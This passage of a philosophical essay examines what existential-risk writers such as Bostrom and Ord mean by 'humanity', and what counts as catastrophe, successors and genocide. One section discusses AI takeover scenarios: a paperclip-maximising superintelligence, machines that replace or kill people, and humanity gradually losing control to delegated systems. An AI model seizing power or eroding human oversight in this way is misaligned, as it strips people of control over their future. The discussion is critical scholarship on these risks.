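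Ord keeps the word "humanity" but explains humanity's importance by what people can do. Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying that "humans are the only beings we know of that are responsive to moral reasons". If people fail, he says, the capacity to push the world towards what is best or just will vanish. In this third sense, humanity matters because of the good it can still bring about, including good for animals and other non-humans.

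The fourth meaning is the sum of everyone alive now or in the future. In a 2019 talk, Ord said one way to understand the stakes is as "all of the value in all of the lives in every future generation". An article in The New York Review of Books describes Parfit's last step, from a war that kills 99 per cent of people to one that kills everyone, as a vast reduction in "the sum of possible human happiness".

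The size of this sum depends almost entirely on who counts. Bostrom's most cautious estimate, 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, covers people with ordinary bodies on Earth. A critical essay on longtermism in UMBAU's *Philosophy Against the Present* reports his estimate for simulated human minds as roughly 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience, or 10<sup>52</sup> lives of a hundred years each. That is 10<sup>36</sup> times the cautious estimate. Part of the increase comes from settling space, but most of these minds would have no biological body. Using the larger number therefore assumes that software can belong to humanity.

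Ord also speaks of humanity as a single agent, which is the fifth meaning. In the talk, he places present-day humanity "in its earliest infancy", with "a vast and extraordinary adulthood" ahead of it. He also thinks humanity has more power over its fate than any individual does, because an illness or a war can strike a person from outside, whereas "humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control".

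### The trouble with growing up

The comparison with a growing person makes long-term caution look like prudence, but the people who make the sacrifices are not the ones who benefit. A teenager who drives recklessly may lose sixty good years, and one who slows down will enjoy those years as an adult. A species that builds weapons recklessly may lose millions of years, but people who make sacrifices during humanity's "infancy" will be dead long before its "adulthood". The benefit to later people may be a good reason for the sacrifice, but making it is an act of generosity or duty rather than prudence. UMBAU cites Karl Popper's objection to using one generation's suffering as a means to the happiness of a later one, which is easy to miss when humanity is pictured as a single person.

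The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty raised a different difficulty in his 2009 essay *The Climate of History*. He argued that climate change forces historians to think of human beings as a species, because humans have together become a geological force. Yet nobody experiences being a species. A person can know what it is like to be a parent, a worker or a refugee, but can only infer that they belong to *Homo sapiens*. Chakrabarty thought that a shared danger might create a new kind of "we", though nobody could yet describe it, and he did not conclude that people should stop thinking about the species.

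Ord tries to give readers a sense of this "we" by turning to the past. About 10,000 generations built the knowledge and institutions that people now rely on, and he writes of being "overwhelmed with gratitude" to the hundred billion people who have died. This is one of the more persuasive passages in the talk, because people do feel loyalty to communities too large to experience directly. Indians, for example, can think of themselves as a nation even though none of them has met more than a tiny fraction of the others. But loyalty alone does not give people a way to make decisions together. When Ord says that humanity controls its own future, he is describing a power that people would have if they could agree on how to use it.

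### Successors

Ord's definition covers non-human successors. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that if people "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", readers should count those agents as part of humanity. People must have brought the successors into being, and the successors must be able to respond to moral reasons. A machine that single-mindedly filled the Earth with paperclips would meet only the first condition, while crows that evolved into a thoughtful, civilised species after people died out would meet only the second.

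Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" seems to include the crows, but in 2009 he wrote that the fate of such a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". Convergence Analysis therefore prefers to speak of humanity "or its descendants". It also considers leaving out humanity and defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the universe. It rejects this definition because the death of everyone on Earth might then not be an existential catastrophe if enough decent aliens lived elsewhere.

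The narrower wording has the opposite problem, as Convergence Analysis admits. If others would have made equally good use of our part of the universe, an existential catastrophe might in theory do little harm. The essay accepts this oddity, partly to stay consistent with established usage. But the preference for our descendants needs a stronger defence. Someone who cares only about the total amount of good has no reason to mind whether our descendants or the crows' produce it. Anyone who does mind has some attachment to humanity that this theory of value does not include.

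In *Human Extinction*, Émile Torres distinguishes two kinds of extinction. Terminal extinction occurs when our species disappears forever, and final extinction occurs when it also leaves no successors. If flourishing machines replaced us, our extinction would be terminal but not final. Torres argues that longtermists object mainly to final extinction and could accept terminal extinction if the successors were good enough.

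Bostrom's and Ord's definitions support this reading, since neither treats the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as an existential catastrophe in itself. This does not mean that either of them would welcome it. Killing eight billion people to make room for better beings would be mass murder, and a definition of existential risk is not meant to cover all of morality. But people could also stop having children and peacefully hand the world over to machines, and on these definitions that might not be a catastrophe of any kind.

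### Hecker's paradox

Hecker, writing two years before Ord's book appeared, thought the problem was more fundamental than loose wording. In Hecker's view, existential risk researchers want to save humanity by a logic that "cannot make sense of this concept to begin with".

The argument starts from how modern science and technology treat things. Scientists explain a thing by the processes that produce it, and engineers who understand those processes can in principle change the result. On this view, nothing has to stay as it is, including human lifespans, bodies and minds, which are also products of processes that somebody might one day alter.

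Suppose that researchers judge the future by the best that technology could make possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord come close to saying so when they remark, in a line Hecker quotes, that the standard definition compares us with "the most optimistic potential we could reach". By this measure, people as they are now are one form of conscious experience, and technology might produce others. If a trait such as intelligence or kindness makes people worth saving, technology might be able to produce more of it in something else. The theory therefore gives no reason to keep human beings rather than replace them with something better, although researchers developed it because they wanted to keep human beings.

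Hecker illustrates the danger with an image from C. S. Lewis. A window's transparency is good because it lets us see the opaque garden behind it. Someone who could also see through the garden, and through everything behind it, would see nothing. Hecker thinks that people who regard every human limit as negotiable will likewise eventually have no reason left to want to change them.

UMBAU makes a related moral objection. Transhumanists see enhancement as endless, so the essay asks when people will stop being instruments of humanity's potential and start living in it. It also argues that total utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much well-being as possible, treats a person as "a container of value", so there would be nothing wrong with replacing people with larger containers.

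Hecker's paradox combines the claim that existential risk researchers have no standard of value apart from technology with the claim that whatever standard they have does not single out human beings. The first claim is wrong, and Hecker's chapter on artificial intelligence contains much of the evidence against it.

### What the machines are supposed to want

That chapter discusses superintelligence, usually defined as a system that outperforms people in practically every field. Its 2018 account of what machines could do is long out of date, but its conceptual argument does not depend on that account. Researchers worry about superintelligence partly because of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and it converts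 everything it can reach into them, including people. It would not need to hate people to do this, because, as Yudkowsky writes in a line Hecker quotes, "you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

Existential risk researchers treat the paperclip machine as a standard example of disaster. If they measured value by technological power, they would consider it their field's greatest success, so they must be judging it by something else. With the orthogonality thesis, they explicitly warn against confusing capability with worth.

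They also answer the claim that nothing alterable can serve as a standard. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he judges the pill by his current values, and by those values more killing would be worse. He can use those values to decide whether to take the pill even though the pill would alter them. People considering whether to change human nature can likewise judge the change by their current values, though agreeing on an answer will be harder for them than deciding would be for Gandhi.

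The computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for making AI safe gives this role to present people directly. He suggests building machines whose only purpose is to realise human values. The machines would start out uncertain about what those values are and learn about them by observing people's choices. Hecker describes this proposal but does not seem to notice how badly it fits the paradox, since it makes actual human beings the standard and requires the most powerful technology ever built to defer to them.

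Hecker argues that in these debates AI safety researchers have belatedly discovered a problem Heidegger had raised, which they treat as one of engineering. The paperclip machine treats everything as stock to be used, just as Heidegger feared people would. Hecker adds that a machine has to recognise human beings before it can share human values. To a superintelligence, the world might be no more than patterns of atoms, and no law of physics distinguishes the patterns that are people from the rest. Hecker calls this first step, teaching the machine our categories, "ontology-alignment".

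This is only partly convincing. Children learn to recognise people from examples, without a definition, and a machine could do the same without building the concept up from atoms. But examples don't help where people disagree. The way we use the word "human" doesn't settle whether a dying woman's mind, uploaded to a computer, would be a human being that the machine must protect, so a machine that learned the word from us would share our uncertainty.

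### Could they take our place?

Many researchers argue that human-level machine intelligence must be possible in principle because brains already exist. The philosopher Huw Price says that most of the work "is done with the glob inside our skulls", and that anyone who understood the glob could do the same thing artificially. Some critics regard such expectations as a kind of faith, but Hecker argues that the researchers are only being consistent. If science can explain everything in nature, and technology can reproduce whatever science explains, then technology can reproduce intelligence too. This view treats intelligence, which was supposed to be what distinguished humans, as one arrangement of matter among others.

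The argument would show that machines could have minds like ours, but not that nothing would be lost if they replaced us. Suppose a company could build an exact copy of your sister, with all her memories. If your sister then died, you would still have lost her, even if the copy were a person with a good life of her own. People can value human beings in the same way, as the particular creatures they are, even if other creatures could be just as clever and happy.

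Hecker also notices that researchers switch between two ideas of intelligence. They define superintelligence by comparing it with everything a human mind can do, but when they explain the danger, they describe a mindless process that pursues a fixed goal very effectively. Hecker does not apply the distinction to succession, but it matters most there. A machine of the first kind might be a successor in Ord's sense, while one of the second kind could do everything people do, including writing moral philosophy, with no mind to which any of it mattered. Someone who watched only a machine's behaviour might not be able to tell which kind it was.

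The chapter ends with researchers' hopes for AI. Bostrom thinks that a well-designed superintelligence would almost eliminate the risk from asteroids and natural pandemics and reduce many man-made risks. Yudkowsky calls smarter-than-human intelligence the way out of humanity's "high-mortality phase". Hecker asks what it would mean to be human beside such a machine and answers that any such future must be post-human. Hecker concludes that humanity's best hope "to rescue itself is to end itself".

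A machine could deflect asteroids for a population of unaltered people who grow old and die as they do now, but those people might lose control of their future. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any real influence over where civilisation is going, because they delegated one decision after another to systems that seemed more reliable. Each step might have been reasonable when they took it. The species would still exist and might be very happy, but humanity, which Ord compares to a growing person, would have become permanently dependent on these systems.

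### Five cases

The table shows whether each of five cases is a catastrophe for humanity under each of the five meanings. If humanity means the species or Earth-originating intelligent life, a case counts only if it dies out. If it means the bearer of future value or the sum of persons, a case counts if most of what was possible has been lost for good. If it means a single agent, a case counts if the agent has died or has permanently lost the power to choose its own course.

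| Case | The species | Earth-originating intelligent life | Bearer of future value | Sum of persons | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and nothing replaces them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flourishing machine minds replace people | Yes | No | No | No, if the machines are persons | Depends how it happens |
| People live as farmers for a million years, then die out | Only at the end | Only at the end | Yes | Yes | Only at the end, if they chose this life |
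| A tyranny rules the world for ever | No | No | Yes | Depends how well people live | Yes |
| One people is destroyed and the rest live on | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the first row is "yes" in every column, and most work on pandemics and nuclear war aims to prevent that case. The last row is "no" in every column, which ought to be troubling. Someone who thinks of humanity as essentially plural, as Arendt did, would need to add a column in which the destruction of a people counts.

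In the second row, the answer for the single agent depends on how the change happened. If machines grew out of human institutions over several centuries and carried on human projects, the change might resemble a person growing up. If they seized power and killed everyone, it would be more like one person murdering another and taking their place. Either way, the same machines could be running the same flourishing civilisation a thousand years later, so someone who looks only at the value of the outcome cannot distinguish the two cases.

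The farmers look like a failure in the fourth column mostly because they die out early. If there were always a billion of them and each lived for fifty years, there would be 20 trillion over a million years. That is 2,500 times the number of people alive today but only one five-hundredth of Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>. Over a billion years, there would be 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, twice his estimate. Farming is a catastrophe in itself only if the comparison includes people on other planets or minds in computers.

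The tyranny is an awkward case for the view that humanity is the sum of persons. Cotton-Barratt and Ord supposed that nothing good would happen under the regime in their example. But another tyrant might keep a large population fairly content for a billion years, and the total happiness could then be enormous. Most people would still think that something had gone badly wrong. Treating humanity as a single agent accounts for this judgement better, because the agent has lost the power to choose, however pleasant its life is.

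### Is an open definition better?

Defenders can reply that a broad and partly open definition is a strength. The species boundary is a poor guide to what matters, as the example of gradual evolution shows. On this view, leaving the concept open is also modest, because present people are unlikely to settle which futures are worth having. Fixing the meaning of "humanity" now might rule out changes that wiser descendants would welcome, and Ord wants those descendants to have time to consider the question.

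The open definition works well for the first and fourth rows because both catastrophes take away the choices it was meant to protect. Nobody needs a theory of the human to see that universal death is terrible, or that a regime nobody can ever remove leaves people no chance to reconsider.

Ord's test is whether the successors are moral agents. It works less well for machines, because a machine might follow moral arguments perfectly and feel nothing. People would have to judge whether the machines had experiences before handing over the world to them. If they handed it over and the machines had none, the result would be one of Bostrom's flawed realizations, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake.

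The field's own reasoning does offer some protection here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine civilisation would be worth 100 if its members were conscious and nothing if they were not, and that the chance of consciousness is 80 per cent. Handing over now has an expected value of 80. Waiting a thousand years to find out would lose very little by Bostrom's standards. People could then hand over and get nearly all of the 100 if the machines would be conscious, or carry on themselves if not. They should therefore wait, so long as they can keep the other risks low in the meantime.

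This is a reason to keep human beings in charge while the matter is uncertain, and it doesn't depend on any special attachment to the species. But it no longer applies once somebody proves that the machines are conscious and happier than we are. A researcher who cares only about the amount of value would then have no objection to a peaceful replacement, and anyone who still objected would have to value human beings for their own sake. Without its exaggerations, Hecker's paradox comes down to this point, which applies to the theory of value rather than to technology.

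The example of the farmers shows that the definition is less open than its defenders suggest. Bostrom's version leaves open what humanity may become, but requires it to reach technological maturity. Beings with no bodies, no parents and no biological connection to us can therefore count as humanity's success, while recognisably human people who live good lives for a million years without reaching that maturity count as its failure. If modesty is a good reason not to decide in advance what humanity is, it is an equally good reason not to decide in advance that such a life would be a disaster.

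Sienicki and Sienicki suggest a more cautious approach. They ask separately whether human beings survive, whether civilisation keeps the capacity it needs, and whether people still have real influence over their future, instead of using one word to cover everything. They treat biological extinction as existential by default because they assume humanity's prospects would disappear with the species. Anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects has to define what would count as continuity and revise the classification accordingly.

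This puts the burden of proof in the right place, because a mistaken handover could not be undone. It would also immediately show what the farmers keep and what they lack. But it does not identify who has influence. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 and 1 and acknowledge that the number does not show how influence is distributed, so a world in which a few rich countries decided for everybody might still score well.

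## Whose losses drop out when only the whole species counts?

None of the five meanings of "humanity" makes the destruction of a single people a catastrophe for humanity. Bostrom accepted this from the start. In 2002 he gave genocide and permanent enslavement as examples of "local terminal" risks, noting in brackets that genocide had "happened to several Indian nations". In his scheme, a risk is terminal for a group if it would kill its members or cripple them so badly that they could never live the sort of life they aspire to. He calls a terminal risk existential only if it threatens everyone.

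Bostrom lists disasters that have shaped people's attitudes to risk, including Chernobyl, both world wars, smallpox, the Black Death and AIDS. He calls them tragic for those affected, but writes that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In his view, they have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species. In 2013 he added a graph of world population over the previous century, and wrote in the caption that the Spanish flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register".

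### What a population graph can register

The figures support the caption. Common estimates of Second World War deaths start at about 60 million, and about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1940.

$$\frac{60\ \text{million}}{2300\ \text{million}} \approx 2.6\%$$

The Second World War killed 60 million people, fewer than the world normally added in three years. The world's population was then growing by roughly 1 per cent, or 23 million people, a year. The deaths averaged 10 million a year over six years, which slowed that growth but did not reverse it. On a graph ten centimetres high that runs from zero to seven billion, 60 million people take up less than a millimetre.

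The table shows how different the same deaths look as a share of the whole species and as a share of the people who suffered them. The figure of 50 million for the Americas comes from Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, quoted in Whyte's *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018). It is uncertain because nobody counted the population before Europeans arrived. The last row is an invented example.

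| Loss | Number of people | Share of world population | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 60 million | 2.6% | varies by country |
| Jews killed in the Holocaust | 6 million | 0.26% | about two-thirds of Europe's Jews |
| Indigenous peoples of the Americas after 1492 | 50 million | about 10% | perhaps 90% |
| A people of 3,000, all killed in 1940 | 3,000 | 0.0001% | 100% |

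The world's Jewish population fell sharply in the 1940s and is still smaller than it was in 1939, although the world's total population has more than tripled since then. This loss does not show in the total for the species because births anywhere offset deaths elsewhere.

The third row is a problem for Bostrom even on his own scale. Smallpox, which he counts among the "ripples", caused many of the deaths in the Americas. As a share of everyone then alive, the total loss there was nearly four times that of the Second World War, but his graph leaves it out because it begins in 1900.

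Bostrom's claim about the long-term fate of the species is also hard to defend. The United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. Bostrom calls the first atomic test the first man-made existential risk, so a war he counts as a ripple led to a risk he considers existential. He could reply that somebody would eventually have built the bomb anyway. But he also thinks the order and timing of inventions can decide whether humanity survives, and the war changed both.

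Schuster and Woods, in *Endgame Philosophy*, misread the graph as an attempt to prove that these calamities were not existential. Bostrom used it to warn readers against imagining extinction as only slightly worse than a world war. He added that the main loss in extinction would be the future, not the sharp drop in population.

Schuster and Woods nevertheless see the graph as an example of the kind of talk that Adorno attacked in *The Jargon of Authenticity*, his book on the solemn vocabulary of Heidegger and other existential thinkers. Adorno thought that people who invoked humanity in general could make a self-interested act look like public service while doing nothing for the hungry. "Humanity" then became "the most general and empty form of privilege". On this reading, Bostrom reduces the victims to a data point and moves on because the total went up.

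Adorno's complaint fits another passage in the 2013 paper better than it fits the graph. Bostrom writes that altruism is too scarce to waste on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Someone who takes this advice could do nothing about present hunger and still claim to be serving humanity. That claim is empty unless the work on existential risk makes extinction less likely, and we can't determine from Adorno's argument whether it does.

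### Does genocide meet the field's own test?

Schuster and Woods also make a more ambitious argument, that genocide meets Bostrom's definition of existential risk because it permanently constrains humanity's potential. People who commit genocide want to change the human condition permanently. They try to remove some ways of being human from the earth and to install a new one under their own rules.

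Schuster and Woods support this with Arendt's account of the Nazi camps. Arendt wrote that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature itself", and she described the camps as laboratories for testing such changes. The camps deprived prisoners of access to politics, and with it the ability to act among other people. Schuster and Woods add that every genocide proves that nothing in the human condition stops people from destroying one another's humanity, so the threat extends to everyone, including people who are not currently persecuted.

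The argument works well against one of Bostrom's examples. He classes "a Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from it, but he has stipulated the decade. In 1941 nobody knew how long the Nazi empire would last or how far it would spread. The chance that it would rule the whole world forever was small, but Bostrom counts the first atomic test, in July 1945, as the first man-made existential risk merely because some physicists feared an outcome that was in fact impossible. By that standard, Hitler's war was an existential risk until Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

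The argument is much harder to extend to every genocide. The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed hundreds of thousands of people, but they had no prospect of remaking humanity outside their own region. Bostrom's definition requires a loss that is permanent and drastic, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord's version requires the loss of a large fraction of expected value. The destruction of a people is permanent, but whether it is drastic for humanity depends on how much of humanity's value that people carried. There are thousands of peoples, so even if each is irreplaceable, the loss of one leaves most of the total value in place.

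Ways of being human also disappear without any catastrophe. The abolition of slavery ended the plantation owner's way of life, and nobody needs to regret that. Schuster and Woods could answer that abolition did not kill the plantation owners. But that answer suggests that genocide is terrible mainly because of what the killers do to their victims, and a theory of humanity's potential is badly suited to measuring that harm.

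Arendt's later version of the point avoids this difficulty. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she described genocide as an attack on human diversity, without which the word "humanity" would have no meaning. On this view, murdering one people wrongs all of humanity, however well the other peoples do afterwards. Her claim is about who is wronged, not how much of the future is lost, so it can be true even if the genocide does not meet Bostrom's definition.

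The 2013 paper contains some support for her view. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams to show that non-utilitarians should also want to prevent extinction. Adams describes the future of humanity as a vast shared project that includes people's cultural traditions "in all their accidental historic and ethnic diversity". Anyone who agrees with him should also regard the destruction of a people as damage to the project, but Bostrom does not mention this.

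His diagram of risks in the same paper has a related flaw. He added rows for harms that reach later generations, and his examples include the destruction of an original Picasso painting, but he left genocide in the local row. When a people dies out, every later generation loses that people's language, stories and knowledge, so the scope of the loss should be at least as wide as that of the painting.

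### Worlds that have already ended

Schuster and Woods say there is no evidence that Bostrom, or anyone else in the field, has studied what Indigenous peoples have said about genocide. Their main example of what the field is missing is Whyte's work, which is about climate change rather than extinction. Whyte objects to stories that describe the climate crisis as a coming fall from stability into catastrophe. Drawing on Candis Callison's work, he argues that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through the hardships many others dread most, such as ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation.

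In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States forced many Potawatomi people out of the Great Lakes region to Kansas and Oklahoma. They arrived in a different climate and lost ancient relationships with the plants and animals of their homeland. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer says that present-day warming "once again" forces them to adapt to a changed climate. Whyte also reports that he and Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, agreed in a conversation that when a people loses access to an important plant, the loss can be comparable to the plant's extinction. A biologist who counts species would record no loss, because the plant still grows somewhere else.

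Whyte says that his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia in which their people live with "dramatically curtailed collective agency". This closely resembles Bostrom's phrase about drastically curtailing the potential of intelligent life. Both describe a group that has lost control of its future, but only Bostrom's definition requires the group to include everyone.

This does not mean that Indigenous peoples have already been through what existential risk researchers fear most, and Whyte never says that they have. He can write about the disaster because his people survived it, but nobody would be left to write about human extinction. Other peoples did not survive. The activist Winona LaDuke, quoted in *Endgame Philosophy*, says that over 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere.

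Whyte's material is most useful to the field for studying recovery. Parfit's argument about nuclear war assumes that any survivors would rebuild. The peoples of the Americas are among the few real cases of societies that lost most of their members within a few generations. Whyte describes how the Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, traditionally moved political authority between clans, villages and other bodies as the seasons changed. Researchers on recovery might want to know about this kind of flexibility. The cases also suggest that "recovery" is too simple a word, since a people can survive and grow in number without regaining its land or self-government.

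Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world people mean when they say that the end of the world is approaching. They criticise popular works on human extinction, global catastrophic risk and ecological collapse, arguing that the works' assumptions reveal a concern with "securing white futures" rather than with the future in general. They contrast these works with the futures imagined by Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour, which they find more just.

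The economist Robin Hanson, one of the writers Mitchell and Chaudhury criticise, replied in the blog post *Bizarre Accusations*. In a 2008 book chapter, he had suggested protecting humanity from extinction with refuges whose occupants would include hunter-gatherers. Hanson says that Mitchell and Chaudhury accused him of a racist plan to enslave hunter-gatherers. He compares his proposal to suggesting an experienced hunter-gatherer as a guide for a long hike, and says anyone would assume he meant to hire the guide.

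Hanson is right that needing someone's skills does not imply enslaving them. But paying people for their work does not give them a say in its purpose. A hunter-gatherer in a refuge would be there to restart humanity, and might not want to restart the kind of society that built the refuge. Mitchell and Chaudhury can therefore fairly ask Hanson whose world is to continue. Their answer about motives needs much more evidence. Someone who wants to stop an asteroid or a pandemic from killing everybody is protecting people of every colour, whatever else they believe.

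Critics of the idea of apocalypse also disagree among themselves. *Apocalypse from Below*, a political theory article, places Mitchell and Chaudhury among green thinkers who believe that apocalyptic thinking leads to authoritarian and discriminatory responses to the climate crisis. Other theorists have recently tried to reclaim the apocalypse. If "the world" means a political order rather than the human race, people oppressed by that order may have good reason to want it to end.

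### Who would get a seat?

In *Whose Survival?*, Højme (2019) imagines that an asteroid will hit the Earth in six months and that the only way to save humanity is to send a few spacecraft to start a colony elsewhere. He thinks most of the seats would go to the rich, the powerful and the well connected. As evidence, he points out that Cold War governments planned to save royalty, officials and senior officers in a nuclear war.

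Any lifeboat with too few seats raises this problem, whatever theory its builders hold. Højme's example is more damaging to Bostrom's rule Maxipok. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can fund only one of two projects. It can try to deflect the asteroid, with a 90 per cent chance of saving everyone, or build a colony for 10,000 people, with a 95 per cent chance that the colony lasts. Maxipok favours the colony, because under that rule only the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe matters. On average, the colony would save 9,500 of the people now alive, and deflection would save 7.2 billion.

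Bostrom can avoid this problem, because he says that Maxipok is a rule of thumb and that preventing existential catastrophe is not the only moral end. A government could choose deflection for the sake of other ends. But its reasons would have to come from outside Maxipok, as would any reasons for allocating the seats by lottery instead of by auction.

Højme uses Judith Butler's idea of grievability to explain the problem. Butler, an American philosopher, calls a life grievable if its end would count as a loss. People who cannot rely on food or shelter, or on anyone to help them if they get into trouble, become ungrievable. Højme argues that Bostrom's universal concept of "Earth-originating intelligent life" leaves such people out. He borrows Adorno's idea that things never fit into a concept "without leaving a remainder".

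This misdescribes Bostrom's arithmetic. Bostrom assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, so a refugee counts for as much as a billionaire. Losses among the living, including the refugee's, become tiny by comparison only when Bostrom adds 10<sup>16</sup> future lives to the same sum. Højme also exaggerates when he says that Parfit's reasoning makes extinction "infinitely worse" than the death of nearly everyone. Parfit said only that the difference between those two outcomes was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the death of nearly everyone.

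Højme has better evidence from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which discusses whose wishes an extremely capable AI system should learn from. Bostrom says that leaving people out of this group would not mean disregarding their wishes and well-being, but concedes that the system might serve the interests of people in the group better than those of people outside it. Some people's interests could then count for less because of who they were, even without considering future generations.

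Davidson (2022) connects the same worry to the field's donors in *Extinctiopolitics*, whose subtitle refers to "the Billionaires' Exodus from Earth". He starts from biopolitics, Michel Foucault's term for government that manages the life and health of a population. Extinctiopolitics, as Davidson uses the word, aims to optimise humanity's future life by predicting and preventing whatever might annihilate it.

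A space colony that could support itself would be a success for the species even if everyone on Earth then died. Musk, one of the field's donors, runs a rocket company whose stated aim is to settle Mars. But most of the field's practical proposals, such as vaccines and asteroid deflection, would protect the people who stay on Earth, and Thorstad's objections to space settlement suggest that it would do little to make humanity safe anyway.

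Davidson also compares the field's picture of extinction to what Sigmund Freud called a screen memory, which stands in for something more painful and hides it. He argues that when people imagine the death of the species, they are partly thinking of present disasters, above all the climate crisis, but in a way that obscures the social conditions behind them. This is hard to test. Ord may rank climate change well below engineered pandemics simply because he thinks it much less likely to end humanity. But even if Ord is right about the probabilities, a disaster that could kill a hundred million people will seem minor to anyone who asks only whether it could kill everyone.

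### Is "local" a judgement of importance?

Bostrom's first defence is that he was classifying risks, not saying how much they matter. In 2002 he wrote that to call a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". He added that a world war could be a terminal risk for persecuted ethnic groups. In 2013 he used the wrongness of genocide as a premise, arguing that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. Critics who accuse him of callousness usually omit these passages.

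But Bostrom also ranks the categories in the 2013 paper. With probability held constant, he writes, risks "become more serious" as their scope and severity increase, so an existential risk is more serious than an equally probable genocide. He valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at a hundred million lives, over sixteen times the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. In Thorstad's high-risk example, the same reduction is worth 500 lives. Whether preventing a genocide ranks above slightly reducing the risk of extinction therefore depends heavily on how long and how safe the future will be.

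Bostrom can also point out that extinction would destroy every threatened people along with everyone else. This is true, and a good answer to anyone who thinks only the privileged have reason to fear an engineered pandemic. But it does not show that preventing extinction is what a threatened people needs most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small people in the Amazon has a 10 per cent chance of dying out this century because of land seizures and disease, and that human extinction adds a separate 2 per cent risk. Its chance of surviving both is 88.2 per cent. Halving the extinction risk would raise this to 89.1 per cent, and halving the local risk to 93.1 per cent.

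Measures to protect humanity can put particular peoples in danger. In The Good Robot's interview *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, Schuster and Woods recall a lecture by a well-known scholar in the field who wanted research on making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the Earth. They say that most of these volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that the lecturer said nothing about asking them. If an eruption saved the species but ruined one island, counting only the survival of the species would leave out the islanders' losses.

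In the same interview, Schuster and Woods concede that the field is changing fast and that their book is mainly about its early model. Many researchers now study future threats and human suffering whether or not a disaster could end humanity, often using the broader category of global catastrophic risk. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that this category lacks "a single crisp definition", which makes it hard to say whose losses it covers.

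*Global Catastrophic Risks*, the 2008 book that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković, contains a well-known attempt to define a global catastrophe. A disaster that killed 10 million people would count and one that killed 10,000 would not, but the book leaves the range between them vague. The Second World War easily qualifies. The murder of six million Jews, taken by itself, falls in the vague range, and the killing of an entire people of 3,000 does not qualify. This broader category therefore includes many of the losses that Bostrom's definition of existential risk leaves out, but it still measures them by the number of dead.

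The United Nations Genocide Convention of 1948, by contrast, defines genocide by the intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "in whole or in part", and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Existential risk researchers could keep their definition and also record, for each disaster they study, which peoples it would destroy and how much of each.

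## Does the framework leave out social and political causes?

How people live partly determines how many of them a disaster kills and which peoples it destroys. An earthquake that breaks windows in one city can flatten another where builders ignored the rules. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp complain that existential risk researchers study hazards but neglect what makes societies vulnerable to them. They also argue that the field has built a disputed theory of value into its definition of existential risk, and that a small, unrepresentative group makes choices on everyone's behalf. Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute when the paper first appeared in 2021, so she, like Kemp, was criticising her own colleagues.

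### Values inside the definition

The techno-utopian approach, as Cremer and Kemp describe it, consists of three beliefs:

1. A future with the best possible technology could contain an enormous amount of well-being, mainly because posthuman lives would be richer than ours.
2. Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe.
3. People therefore have an overwhelming duty to make sure they reach it, by exceptional means if necessary.

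These beliefs draw on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, which Cremer and Kemp describe as the view that effects on the far future should determine what people do now. They call the approach an ideal type. Authors can differ over parts of it, just as capitalist countries differ from one another, but Cremer and Kemp find most of it in the field's best-known books.

An ideal type is convenient for critics, because an objection to one author's utilitarianism can seem to count against another author who rejects it. Ord, for instance, also appeals to obligations between generations. Cremer and Kemp reply that such obligations explain why people should care about extinction, but not why the distant future should outweigh people alive today. This seems right, since someone can feel they owe it to their ancestors to keep humanity going without thinking that 10<sup>16</sup>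 possible descendants matter more than a present famine.

Bostrom's 2013 account of existential risk openly refers to technological maturity, so readers who reject that goal can say so. Cremer and Kemp think Ord's vaguer phrase, "humanity's longterm potential", makes the values behind it harder to see. Ord leaves open what that potential is, yet he counts a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp ask why a long future without industry should be abhorrent to someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality.

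In the forum discussion of *Democratising Risk*, one reader answered that nearly half of all children would die in such a future. This is a good answer that does not depend on transhumanism or astronomical numbers of future people. But it is a reason to want clean water, vaccines and enough industry to supply them, which is far less than technological maturity.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that humanity can make itself safe first and choose its values later, as Ord hopes, because many ways of becoming safer favour one future over another. People who think humanity's potential lies in overcoming its biological limits see slowing technological progress as a danger, while others see it as a precaution. Cremer and Kemp's example is AI, which Ord ranks as the largest source of existential risk this century. They point out that *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe, but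 not stopping its development or letting citizens decide whether to stop it.

Their remedy is to divide the subject into four:

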